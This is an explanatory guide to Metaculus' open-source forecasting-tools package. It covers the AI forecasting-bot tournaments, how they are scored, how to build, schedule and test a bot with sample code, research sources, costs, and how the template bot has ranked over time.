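# The Metaculus forecasting-tools package for building AI forecasting bots

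## What the package is and the tournaments it serves

forecasting-tools is an open-source Python package for writing forecasting bots: programs that answer questions about the future with a language model and submit the answers with no human involved. Metaculus, a website where people put probabilities on future events and receive scores when the outcomes come in, maintains the package and runs the tournaments in which the bots compete. A typical question, in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, an analysis of the Spring 2026 tournament, is whether OpenAI would file the first papers for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A bot written with forecasting-tools fetches such a question from Metaculus, searches for news about it, hands the question and the news to a language model, takes a probability from the model's reply and posts it on the site with an explanation.

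The forecasting-tools package supplies the parts that every bot needs, so developers do not have to write them from scratch. It includes a connection to Metaculus, ready-made bots to copy or alter, several research tools, a tracker for spending on language models, and a routine that tests a bot's forecasts against those of Metaculus users. Developers can install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

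Metaculus also writes or selects the questions, scores the answers and publishes the analyses, so most of the evidence on how well these bots forecast comes from the organisation that runs the contest.

### Origin, author and versions

As of 25 October 2024, according to a release description on PyPI (2024), the package included a general forecaster that could enter Metaculus' bot competition. It also had tools for finding historical base rates, compiling lists of obscure past events, making rough numerical estimates and ranking the factors that bear on a question. It was not yet ready for general use, because users had to ask the project's owner for some of the settings.

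The package's author is Benjamin Wilson, a research engineer who runs FutureEval, Metaculus' programme for measuring AI forecasting, according to his Foresight Institute profile page, *Benjamin Wilson*. The current version, 0.3.7, came out on 14 November 2026, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *forecasting-tools*. Metaculus hosts the code in its GitHub account. Depscope.dev's package data page, also titled *forecasting-tools*, lists 91 versions by April 2026, or more than one a week. The MIT licence allows anyone to use and change the code, including in closed commercial products, if they keep the copyright notice.

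The package is updated frequently, and its developer does not guarantee that the interfaces will stay the same. In the documentation for version 0.2.17, he labels the package experimental but promises to take special care with the two classes from which most users build their bots.

The package has been downloaded 1.46 million times, including about 116,000 times in the latest 30 days, according to pepy.tech. These counts include automated installs by servers, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the package. Outside developers entered only 111 bots in the Spring 2026 tournament, so most of the downloads probably come from scheduled jobs that reinstall the package each time they run. Almost half of the past quarter's downloads were of one older version, 0.2.92.

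### The package, the template and the notebooks

forecasting-tools is a library, which a developer installs with one command and imports into code of their own. Metaculus keeps a complete small bot in a separate GitHub repository, metac-bot-template. A newcomer copies that repository, adds the access keys for Metaculus and for the model and search services, and then has a template bot that imports forecasting-tools and can enter a tournament. Metaculus puts the set-up time at about thirty minutes and has a video that walks through it. The separate repository came later than the package. In December 2024 the instructions on PyPI still had users copy the package's own repository, where a scheduled job looked for new questions every 15 minutes.

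Before either existed, bot makers started from Google Colab notebooks, documents that run Python code in a web browser. Metaculus offered these in July 2024. The basic notebook fetched current information from Perplexity, an AI search service, and sent a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the starting points offered that summer was already called metac-bot-template, so a mention of that name in an old forum post does not imply that the code used forecasting-tools. Metaculus announced the first tournament's winners on 9 October 2024, about two weeks before the date on that early PyPI description, so the entrants had no package to build on.

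### The tournaments

The first of four quarterly tournaments opened on 8 July 2024 with $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus released five to ten questions each morning and closed them 24 hours later. The two tournaments in 2024 used only binary questions, which have a yes or no answer. The two in the first half of 2025 added multiple-choice questions, where a bot spreads its probability over several options, and numeric questions, where it submits a probability distribution over the possible values.

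Metaculus then replaced the quarterly contests with longer seasons that start every January, May and September. Each season has about $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. The pace suits only bots. In Spring 2026, a new question opened every two hours, day and night, during each week's batch and closed after 90 minutes. Of the 297 questions that counted, 56% were binary, 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice.

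A fourth type, the discrete question, is a numeric question with a limited set of possible answers, such as the number of aircraft that Airbus delivers in a month. Metaculus converts some questions to this type because some bot makers exploited the fact that the answer must be a whole number. Their bots put all the probability in spikes at whole numbers, which raised their scores although their forecasts were no better informed. Humans, who draw their distributions on a screen, could not easily do the same.

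MiniBench, the smaller tournament, runs in back-to-back two-week rounds, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Its questions come from public data such as stock prices, Google Trends and FRED, a database of American economic statistics, and software both writes and resolves them. The organisers expect this automation to make the results slightly noisier but accept that in order to give quick feedback, according to *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, Metaculus' announcement of the Spring 2026 season. MiniBench and the three main seasons together pay out about $175,000 a year.

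Entering a tournament costs little because Metaculus covers participants' model and search costs through donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and a partnership with AskNews, a news-search service (Metaculus, 2026). A developer can join at any point in a season, starting with zero points in the middle of the leaderboard.

Metaculus updates the package along with the tournaments. For Spring 2026, it lowered the maximum probability a bot could assign to any one narrow slice of a numeric range, from 0.59 to 0.2, to match the limit for humans on the website. Developers who used forecasting-tools only had to update the package, while others had to adapt their own code or copy the relevant function.

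### The yardsticks

Until early 2026 Metaculus called the whole programme the AI Forecasting Benchmark; FutureEval is the newer name. It measures the bots against three standards.

Pro Forecasters, or Pros, are people Metaculus selects for an excellent forecasting record and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. In Spring 2026, ten of them answered a random sample of about 100 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see what the Pros had said.

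The Community Prediction is Metaculus' running median of its users' forecasts on a question, with more weight given to recent forecasts. It has ranked among the top ten on the site's global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016.

Metaculus runs its own bots, called Metac Bots. Each uses a different language model, but they share a standard prompt and usually get news from AskNews, so differences between their scores mostly reflect the models. Metac Bots cannot win prizes.

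### The rules

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, the entry page for Spring 2026, lists five basic rules. Metaculus measures the bots' performance against the Community Prediction. Bots must forecast with no human in the loop and explain their reasoning in a comment with each forecast. Each user can have only one prize-eligible bot. Bot makers must also be willing to share the code or a description of the bot, and to let a member of Metaculus inspect the code. Inspection doesn't make the code public, so a company can enter without revealing its methods to competitors.

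The rules of the first tournament require "no human in the loop". The owner's opinion on a question may not influence the bot's forecast, and nobody may paste in forecasts by hand. A developer also may not look at the bot's output on an open question and then adjust the bot, because that lets human judgment influence the forecast. Developers may improve a bot mid-season if they test it on questions that have already closed. A bot may also read anything a human forecaster could read, including public forecasts on other sites, so a good score does not prove that the bot worked out the answer independently.

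In that first tournament, Metaculus kept the explanations private until a question closed, then published them. The explanations earned no points, but a forecast counted only if it included one. Metaculus has since added a survey about how each bot works, which developers must complete to receive prizes.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

All the scores start from the log score. If *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, then

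log score = ln(*p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecast of 100% on the right outcome scores 0, and anything less scores below 0. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how unevenly the rule treats confidence. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong. The log score is also "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

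On a numeric question, the score replaces *p* with the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. Metaculus first adds a small constant to the whole curve to limit how many points a forecaster can lose on a bad miss.

Log scores on easy questions are higher than on hard ones, which makes them awkward for comparing forecasters. The peer score corrects for this by subtracting what everyone else achieved on the same question:

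peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of all the others)

Suppose three bots give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that then happens. Their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a positive score means only that a bot did better than the other forecasters on average. The Community Prediction averages 14.8 against Metaculus' human users, but the same average against other bots is not equivalent because the opponents differ.

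On its main site, Metaculus averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. The spot peer score uses only the forecast that stands at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is when the question closes.

For a comparison between two forecasters or two teams, the peer score reduces to the head-to-head score. With *b* as the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome and *h* as the probability that the Pros gave to it,

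head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

Zero means equal accuracy, and a positive number means that the bots did better.

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the public page of FutureEval, lists several questions on which the bots beat the Pros by a wide margin. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to these questions.

| Question | Pros | Bots | Outcome | Head-to-head score |
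|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China's youth unemployment rate exceed 18.0% for August 2024? | 6% | 62% | Yes | +234 |
| Will Elon Musk attend the Super Bowl in 2025? | 78% | 20% | No | +129 |
| Will a Metaculus bot finish in the top 100 of the Q1 2025 Quarterly Cup? | 0.7% | 81% | Yes | +475 |

The score on the Chinese unemployment question is 100 × ln(0.62 / 0.06), or about +234. If the Pros forecast 95% on a question, the bots forecast 90% and the event happens, the bots lose about 5 points. Their single win on Chinese unemployment would offset 43 such losses. Over 99 questions, one score of +234 moves the average by about 2.4 points, more than the 1.25-point gap between the two teams in Spring 2026.

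A big win is also weak evidence of skill. If Chinese youth unemployment had come in at or below 18.0%, the bots would have lost 91 points. If the Pros' 6% was the right probability, the Pros were unlucky, and the bots' forecast of 62% would lose 71 points on average. The bots gained most on the Quarterly Cup question. Metaculus' explanation is that they were optimistic about AI progress in general and had failed to find out that the entrants in question stood at 277th and 299th place. The Pros knew the rankings but trusted them too much.

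### Why the ranking uses the sum

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their spot peer scores rather than their average because of this kind of luck. A bot that answers four questions and scores +200 on one and zero on the rest has an average of 50, far above the best bot's average of about 19 in Spring 2026. Its sum is 200, while the tenth-place bot that season had about 3,750. A missed question adds nothing to a bot's sum, so a high total requires good forecasts on many questions. Metaculus gives some questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to move together, since otherwise one lucky guess could count several times.

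Ranking bots by the sum of their scores rewards reliably answering questions as well as accuracy. In Spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question but finished fifth, behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 but answered roughly 290 questions to Preseen-Chestnut's 230. Under Metaculus' general rule for tournaments, prize money is proportional to the square of the sum, so a bot with twice the points of another earns four times the money. A bot with a negative total earns nothing.

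## How to build a bot with the package

Once a developer has set up the template bot, the package handles most of the steps between fetching a question and posting a forecast. The documentation for version 0.2.24, from spring 2025, explains these steps with sample code. Later versions support more question types.

### Account, keys and schedule

According to Metaculus' current tournament page, the developer signs up for an ordinary Metaculus account, creates a bot on the settings page and then copies the bot's access token, which works like a password for programs. In October 2024, developers instead registered the bot as a separate user with its own name, password and email address, according to Metaculus' *Instructions Resources for Bot Building*.

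Next, the developer forks metac-bot-template (copies it into their own GitHub account) and stores the keys outside the code. The keys go in a file named `.env` on a personal computer, or in the repository's "secrets" on GitHub, where the scheduled job can use them. In version 0.2.24 the template generally needed only `METACULUS_TOKEN`, plus a key for Exa or Perplexity if the bot searched the web. Larger bots need more keys. For example, *Metaculus Forecasting Bot* by No-Stream lists keys for Metaculus, AskNews, Perplexity, Exa and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account.

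Developers can apply for free access to models and news. For Summer 2026, Metaculus asked them to fill out a form for model credits and to renew their AskNews accounts, as they must every season. It also expected to ask them to use fewer OpenAI credits, because these run out faster than the others.

The last step is to schedule the bot with GitHub Actions, a service that can run it on GitHub's computers at set times, day and night. On each run, the bot looks for open questions in the tournament and forecasts on them. The interval between runs matters because the questions in Spring 2026 opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. A bot that ran every two hours would forecast on either all of them or none, depending on whether its runs fell in the half-hour gaps. Frequent runs avoid this problem, and turning on `skip_previously_forecasted_questions` keeps the developer from paying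 for repeat forecasts on the same question.

GitHub Actions is optional. *Running a Metaculus Forecasting Bot in an Isolated Lane* (Sygnito, 2026) describes a Spring 2026 bot that used version 0.2.85 of the package and a Mac's built-in scheduler.

Before entering a tournament, a developer can try the bot in a testing area that Metaculus opened for the Summer 2026 season. The testing area has one practice question of each type.

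### Fetching a question

The `MetaculusApi` class connects the bot to the website. It can fetch one question by its address or number, all the open questions in a tournament, or questions that match a filter, such as those with at least 40 forecasters.

The bot receives each question as a typed object, a set of named fields whose contents the software has checked. For example, a yes-or-no question becomes a `BinaryQuestion`, with separate fields for the question's text, background, resolution criteria and fine print. The bot runs the forecasting method that matches the question's type. Developers can also fill in a `BinaryQuestion` by hand to get a forecast on a question that Metaculus has never asked.

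Anyone who calls the website directly can confuse a question's two ID numbers, which are not always the same. Forecasts use the question ID, and comments use the post ID, which identifies the page.

### Writing the bot

The package comes with two main ready-made bots. `TemplateBot` is cheap, fast and simple, while `MainBot` did best in the developer's tests but may cost more. Most people build their own bot by inheriting from `TemplateBot`, so their bot behaves like the template except where they replace a method. The four methods to replace in version 0.2.24 are one for research and one each for forecasting binary, multiple-choice and numeric questions.

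The sketch below uses the names from that version. It replaces the research method and the method for binary questions, so the template's own code still handles the other question types.

```python
import asyncio
from forecasting_tools import (
    BinaryQuestion, GeneralLlm, MetaculusQuestion, PredictionExtractor,
    ReasonedPrediction, SmartSearcher, TemplateBot,
)

class StatusQuoBot(TemplateBot):

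    async def run_research(self, question: MetaculusQuestion) -> str:
        task = (
            "Find dated news and official figures that bear on this question: "
            f"{question.question_text}\nRules: {question.resolution_criteria}"
        )
        searcher = SmartSearcher(num_sites_per_search=5, num_searches_to_run=3)
        return await searcher.invoke(task)

    async def _run_forecast_on_binary(
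        self, question: BinaryQuestion, research: str
    ) -> ReasonedPrediction[float]:
        model = GeneralLlm(model="gpt-4o", temperature=0.3)
        reply = await model.invoke(
            f"Question: {question.question_text}\n"
            f"Rules: {question.resolution_criteria}\nNews: {research}\n"
            "Describe what happens if nothing changes, then what could change it. "
            "Finish with a line in the form 'Probability: N%'."
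        )
        value = PredictionExtractor.extract_last_percentage_value(
            reply, max_prediction=0.99, min_prediction=0.01
        )
        return ReasonedPrediction(prediction_value=value, reasoning=reply)

async def main():
    bot = StatusQuoBot(
        publish_reports_to_metaculus=False,
        predictions_per_research_report=5,
        research_reports_per_question=3,
    )
    await bot.forecast_on_tournament(32977)  # Metaculus' bot testing area

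asyncio.run(main())
```

`run_research` returns plain text, which the package passes to the forecasting method. `GeneralLlm` sends the prompt to a model. It works with most providers, retries failed calls and tracks costs. Putting `metaculus/` before a model's name sends the call through Metaculus' account with the provider, though not every model is available that way.

`PredictionExtractor` parses the reply by taking the last percentage in it, which is why the prompt includes an instruction to finish with the answer. If the model adds a remark such as "I am 90% sure of this" after its forecast, the parser takes the 90% instead. The sketch limits the result to between 1% and 99% because the website connection in version 0.2.24 accepts binary forecasts only in that range.

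`GeneralLlm` offers stricter parsing for more complicated answers. The developer specifies the form of the answer, such as a list of names with numbers, and the package calls the model again if the reply doesn't match, up to a set number of tries.

The binary method in the documentation's own example receives the research but leaves it out of the prompt. Developers who start from this example should add the research to the prompt, because otherwise they pay for searches that cannot affect the forecast.

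The bot makes forecasts without posting them when `publish_reports_to_metaculus` is `False`. When this is `True`, the bot posts each forecast and explains it in a comment, as the tournament requires. The package can also save the research and reasoning to a folder.

Some of these names have changed. An early PyPI release used a class called `Gpt4oMetaculusProxy`, where later releases use `GeneralLlm`. The examples for version 0.2.24, unlike those for version 0.2.17, include an `llms` setting, which lets a developer assign one model to forecasting and a cheaper one to summarising. By the start of the Spring 2026 season, the package could also forecast on date questions and on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The seasonal tournaments use neither type. For conditional questions, a bot reuses its existing forecasting methods unless the developer writes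 a new one, according to Metaculus's announcement of the change.

### How many forecasts, and how the bot combines them

The settings in the sketch, which are also those in the documentation's example, ask for three research reports and five predictions from each:

3 reports × 5 predictions = 15 forecasts per question

For each question, the bot therefore runs its research method three times and its forecasting method 15 times. Each research run in the sketch makes three searches, for a total of nine. A season of 300 to 500 questions would need 4,500 to 7,500 forecasts. Metaculus' own Metac Bots search only once and forecast five times per question.

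The 15 forecasts are not independent, because each report is the basis for five of them. A mistake in one report can therefore spoil a third of the forecasts. The five forecasts from a report also tend to be similar if the developer sets the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, to zero, as the documentation's example does.

The documentation for version 0.2.24 describes the next step only as combining the predictions into a final forecast and gives no formula. The formula can greatly affect the result. For example, if two sound reports lead to ten forecasts of 10% and a third report contains an error that leads to five forecasts of 80%, the median is 10% but the mean is 33%.

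Metaculus publishes the rule it uses for a related task, combining the forecasts of several bots into a team forecast. For binary questions, it takes the median. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the distributions. A developer who wants to be certain which rule a bot uses can write it into the bot. No-Stream did this, with a choice of mean, median or "stacking", which combines the separate answers in a further step.

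### The standard prompt

The Metac Bots' standard prompt is about 30 lines long, and Metaculus has changed it little since 2024. The binary version gives the model the role of a professional forecaster in a job interview, followed by the question, background, resolution criteria, fine print, a news summary and today's date. It also states that the resolution criteria have not yet been met, so that the model does not assume the event has already happened.

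Before giving a number, the model must write down:

- how much time is left until the outcome is known
- what the outcome would be if nothing changed
- a scenario that leads to No
- a scenario that leads to Yes

The model then writes out its reasoning. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The reply ends with a probability from 0 to 100%.

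The emphasis on the status quo suits the questions, because many ask whether something new will happen before a deadline, and usually it does not. In the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the tournament's binary questions resolved No, as did 70% of those in Metaculus' main feed, according to Metaculus. The prompt includes no request for a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, so a developer who wants one has to add that request.

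### Numeric questions

A numeric forecast has to cover a range of possible values. Language models are not good at writing hundreds of consistent numbers, so bots commonly ask the model for a few percentiles and compute the rest with ordinary code.

Metaculus expects a cumulative distribution with 201 points. Each point gives the probability that the true value will be at or below a certain level, and the gaps between the points form 200 bins. For a question about the price of a barrel of oil that covers $40 to $140, the points are 50 cents apart. A model might put the 10th percentile at $66, the median at $72 and the 90th percentile at $80.

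The simplest way to fill in the points is to draw straight lines between the stated percentiles. For a price *x* between two of them, *a* and *b*, with cumulative probabilities *A* and *B*,

*F*(*x*) = *A* + (*B* − *A*) × (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

At $69, halfway between $66 and $72, the cumulative probability is 0.1 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.3. The 12 bins between $66 and $72 share a probability of 0.4, or about 0.033 each. The 16 bins between $72 and $80 get 0.025 each.

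Connecting the stated percentiles with straight lines makes the probability density jump at each one. No-Stream uses PCHIP, a smoother method that draws a curve through the same points without letting it fall. A cumulative distribution can never fall, because the price is at least as likely to be within a higher limit as within a lower one.

The code must also allocate the remaining 10% of probability at each end, some of which may belong outside the range if the question allows values there. One entrant in early 2025 told Wilson and Bash, who analysed that season for Metaculus, that a bug had left too little probability outside the range and had lowered the bot's score a lot.

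The opposite mistake is to put almost all the probability outside the range, and the website rejects such forecasts. Some Metac Bots made this mistake in the second quarter of 2025, especially those with weaker models, because their prompt did not mention the upper and lower bounds. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle the bounds better. The rejections keep a bot from getting its very worst scores, but humans have the same protection because the website does not let them enter forecasts that bad either.

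Metaculus caps the probability in each of the 200 bins at 0.2. Since early 2026, bots have had the same cap as humans. If the model in the oil example put the 10th percentile at $71.60 and the 90th at $71.90, 0.8 of the probability would fall in the bin between $71.50 and $72. Under the cap, the bot must spread that 0.8 over at least four bins, or $2. Metaculus expected the cap to affect few forecasts. A forecast can still be very confident, because 0.2 is 40 times what each bin would get from an even spread over the range.

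The `_standardize_cdf` function applies the cap, and developers who build the distribution themselves can run it just before submitting the forecast.

### Choosing a source of research

Most bots built with the package get their information from AskNews, Perplexity or Smart Searcher, the package's own search tool. AskNews supplies news articles. Perplexity searches the web and returns a written answer, so it is easy to add to a bot.

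Smart Searcher combines Exa, a search engine for programs, with a language model that chooses the searches and writes up the results. A developer can restrict it to certain websites, dates or keywords, and its citations link to the exact paragraph in the source. According to the documentation for version 0.2.24, Smart Searcher is more accurate than Perplexity and slightly more expensive.

Metaculus' tests do not show that any of the three is reliably best. In the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash compared three bots that all used OpenAI's o1 but had different sources. One used AskNews, another used Perplexity, and the third used a tool much like Smart Searcher, in which GPT-4o chose the Exa searches and summarised the results. The AskNews bot scored highest, though the margins of error overlapped somewhat. On the 48 binary questions that the Pros also answered, the Perplexity bot placed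 sixth in a field that included all ten Pros.

In the next quarter, the ranking depended on the model. AskNews came first with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, it came third behind two versions of Perplexity. Again, most of the margins of error overlapped. In Spring 2026, Metaculus tried eleven search set-ups with a single model and found no clear winner. No provider has had a consistent advantage across seasons, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. AskNews is a sensible choice for a first bot because it is free for entrants, who can compare their results with those of the Metac Bots.

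### The research helpers

The package also has four specialized research tools. The documentation for version 0.2.17, from early 2025, labels all of them experimental except the key-factor tool and gives reliability ratings for two of the four.

| Tool | What it does | Reliability, according to the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Key Factors Researcher | Finds and ranks the facts that matter most to a question | Useful and accurate "almost every time" |
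| Base Rate Researcher | Estimates how often something has happened in the past | Decent results about half the time |
| Niche List Researcher | Lists past events of a narrow kind and checks each one | No rating; experimental |
| Fermi Estimator | Estimates a quantity from rough assumptions | No rating; experimental |

The key-factor tool writes a set of research questions (26 in the documentation's example) and searches for answers. It turns the results into a long list of facts, scores each one on about eight criteria and returns the highest-scoring facts. For the question of whether Russia would block YouTube, one of the top results was a Russian lawmaker's statement that the authorities would slow the site by up to 70%.

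The niche-list tool might look for every patent case Apple lost between 2000 and 2024. It lists candidates, removes duplicates, checks each remaining case against several criteria and drops those that fail.

The Fermi tool breaks a hard estimate into easier ones, so its answers depend heavily on the assumptions. In a sample output with invented data, it estimates that 2.75 million books are published worldwide each year. In another example from the documentation, a model answers the same question by writing a short program that assumes 200 countries with an average of 50,050 books each, which gives 10.01 million.

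The base-rate tool uses the niche-list and Fermi tools, so errors in either can affect its results. The ratings are the developer's own impressions, and he may have improved the tools since. But a tool that is right only half the time could easily mislead a bot, because the forecasting model cannot easily distinguish good base rates from bad ones. Anyone building a bot that runs unattended would do well to check a sample of base rates by hand before adding the tool.

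### What the template costs to run

*Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, written by a forecaster who entered the tournament and at first paid for the models personally, reports that the unmodified template cost $0.109 per question. Cheaper models, shorter texts and simpler reasoning reduced this to $0.004, or from about $55 to $2 for 500 questions.

The author expected the cheaper bot to forecast less well but had not yet measured the difference. The aim was to run many experiments cheaply, then spend more on the steps that proved to matter. Even without free credits, $55 is a modest cost for someone who only wants to enter a season with the standard template.

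The cost of running the template depends on its current models and settings. In a sample run in the documentation for version 0.2.24, `TemplateBot` answered two questions for about 1.5 cents each.

A developer can limit spending by running the bot inside the package's `MonetaryCostManager`, which raises an error when the total passes a chosen amount. The manager adds a call's cost to the total only after the call finishes. If a bot starts 1,000 calls at once, all of them go through, even if the first few use up the budget.

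## How to test and improve a bot

A tournament gives developers slow and noisy feedback. Questions can take months to resolve, and even a full season may not show which of two good bots is better. According to Metaculus, the 95% confidence intervals for the top ten bots' average scores in Spring 2026 were about 8.5 points wide, and no bot was clearly ahead. A developer who has changed a prompt needs a faster test. The main options are to compare the bot with the crowd on open questions, enter it in MiniBench, or run it on questions that have already resolved.

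### Scoring a bot without waiting for outcomes

The package's `Benchmarker` class runs one or more bots on the same questions and reports each bot's average score, running time and cost. According to the package's PyPI documentation from early 2025, the class randomly samples binary questions that are open, will resolve within a year, have at least 40 forecasters and don't belong to a group. The package also includes a viewer for reading the bots' code and answers.

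The tool can score a bot immediately because it treats the Community Prediction as the true probability. It builds on Metaculus' baseline score, which is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*) for a forecaster who gave probability *p* to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and a forecast of 0.1% for something that happens scores −897. The expected baseline score averages the results for Yes and No, weighted by the Community Prediction *c*:

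expected baseline score = 100 × [*c*(1 + log₂ *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 + log₂(1 − *p*))]

Here *p* is the bot's probability of Yes. If the crowd's forecast is 70%, the bot scores as follows:

| Bot's forecast | Expected baseline score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 8.8 |
| 70% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 7.8 |
| 95% | −34.8 |

No bot can beat the crowd on this measure. A bot's score falls short of the crowd's own score by

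100 × [*c* log₂(*c* / *p*) + (1 − *c*) log₂((1 − *c*) / (1 − *p*))]

which is zero when *p* equals *c* and positive otherwise. A bot that knows more than the crowd therefore loses points for it. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the bot forecasts 80% and the crowd forecasts 70%. The benchmark puts the bot 4.1 points behind the crowd, but over many such questions the bot would actually score 3.7 points more.

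The measure is more useful for telling weak bots from decent ones. It removes the luck of how each question turns out, so it needs fewer questions than a test on real outcomes. The documentation recommends at least 100 questions. In a check on 112 questions, Metaculus found that OpenAI's o1 beat DeepSeek-R1 and that both beat GPT-4o. This was the same order as in the tournament for the first quarter of 2025, although the margins of error overlapped.

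Developers may now find the tool harder to use. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), an interview study of 15 prize-winning bot builders, reports that the forecasting platform has switched off bots' access to the Community Prediction, partly to test them in the more realistic situation where no consensus is available. The study does not name the platform, but Wilson works for Metaculus and it cites a Metaculus notice about the change.

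### Optimising a prompt against the crowd

Metaculus used the expected baseline score to search for a better prompt than its standard one. Wilson describes the search in Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (June 2025). A program had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity write 25 prompts, tested them on 112 questions, then had Gemini rewrite and combine the five best to produce the next 25. After 100 prompts, Wilson ran the best few on 230 new questions. The crowd's own score on those questions was 38.8, so that was the maximum.

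| Model | Standard prompt | Better of the top two optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |

The 90% margins of error ranged from about 4 to 8 points, so only GPT-4.1-nano clearly improved. The prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 also helped o4-mini, another OpenAI model, but they lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the other prompts were clearly worse than the standard one.

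GPT-4.1's 6.5-point gain in the benchmark did not carry over to a live tournament. In Fall 2025, a GPT-4.1 bot with the optimised prompt averaged +2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, while the same model with the standard prompt averaged +4.71, according to Metaculus' May 2026 review of eleven of its analyses. The two-point gap could be chance, since a Metac Bot's average over a season typically has a margin of error of three or four points, so the test doesn't show that the new prompt did harm.

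Overfitting to the original 112 questions is an unlikely explanation, because the gain also appeared on the 230 new ones. Metaculus suggests several other explanations. The Community Prediction may have been out of date on some questions, or the benchmark questions may have differed too much from those in the tournament. The benchmark also used one forecast per question, whereas the live bots combined several.

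In Spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among Metaculus' 65 bots, ahead of bots using newer models such as Grok 4. The approach may therefore still have some value, but developers should confirm any gain on real outcomes. The crowd is also becoming less useful as a target because the best bots are now close to its accuracy.

### MiniBench and backtesting

MiniBench tests a bot on real outcomes within two weeks. The answers don't exist yet when the bot makes its forecasts, so they cannot leak into its research. In Metaculus' Fall 2025 survey of bot makers, 54% said MiniBench was valuable for improving their bots.

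However, one round is too short to detect most improvements. If scores vary as much between questions as in the main tournament, the confidence interval for a good bot's average over 60 questions would be about 19 points wide. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same questions would reduce the noise. One builder told Dhawka and colleagues that some MiniBench questions depended too much on chance to be informative. The organisers have since replaced template questions with AI-generated ones, which may be better.

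Backtesting means running a bot on questions that have already resolved. It can cover hundreds of questions in a day, but the bot may find out the answers in two ways. The language model may have learned them in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited by Metaculus, found a 52% gap in Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) when models had to pretend not to know. The bot's searches may also turn up later information. One builder limited a bot to archived articles, but the archive included one that its publisher had updated after the event. The model never mentioned the new information, but the builder thought it still affected the forecast.

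A safer method is to save the research that the bot gathers while a question is open and reuse it after the question resolves. The reports that forecasting-tools saves can supply this research. One builder in the interview study reruns saved research with a cheaper set of models, then calculates the tournament's peer score. The model's training cutoff must still be earlier than the outcome. Because the research is fixed, this method tests only how well the bot reasons from it. Changes to the search step have to be tested on new questions.

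Backtests can also be expensive. The same builder's bot cost about $1 per question, so a careful test on 100 questions would cost around $100. Another builder's bot cost about €3 per question. Most of these builders earn only a few thousand dollars even in a good season.

It is unclear how much backtesting helps. Mantic, a company whose bot came fourth in Spring 2026, uses it to compare designs, but hobbyists who don't backtest have also finished near the top.

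### Why the template bot fell in the rankings

In the first four tournaments, developers could do very well by putting a strong model into the template and changing little else. The table shows the best Metac Bot's rank each season, according to Metaculus' Spring 2026 analysis.

| Season | Best rank | Model or method |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | GPT-4o |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | o1-preview |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | o1 |
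| Q2 2025 | 2nd | o3 |
| Fall 2025 | 10th | Modified bot with agentic search |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort |

Agentic search lets the model decide what to look up next based on what it has found so far. The best ordinary Metac Bot in Fall 2025 came 14th out of 134.

The template running o1 won in early 2025 partly because most competitors used cheaper models, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. Scaffolding, the code around the model, already made a difference among bots with similar models. A hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot came eighth using only GPT-4o and its smaller version, while the template with GPT-4o came 44th, second to last.

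By Fall 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers in Metaculus' survey were using frontier models. Because the models differed less, scaffolding had more influence on the rankings. The top five bots beat unscaffolded versions of their models by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimates that frontier models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so the scaffolding was equivalent to roughly six to twelve months of model progress. This probably overstates what a typical developer can expect, because luck as well as skill helped some bots reach the top five.

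GreeneiBot2, which won in Spring 2026, shows how much a scaffolded bot can do. Its maker says it runs several research processes in parallel, including news searches and two of Perplexity's research models. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will determine the answer and has a model read them. It then makes several forecasts, checks them against the platform's rules and combines them.

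A developer who wants a working example could start with No-Stream's bot, which competes as nostreambot. It was the highest-placed open-source bot in both Fall 2025 (9th) and Spring 2026 (11th). Its code, in the *metaculus-bot* repository, uses forecasting-tools for its Metaculus connection, question types and model calls. The bot combines several frontier models. Its author, Jan Flatley-Feldman, included Grok because its errors tend to differ from those of the other models. The bot takes its PCHIP smoothing of numeric forecasts from another public bot, Panshul42.

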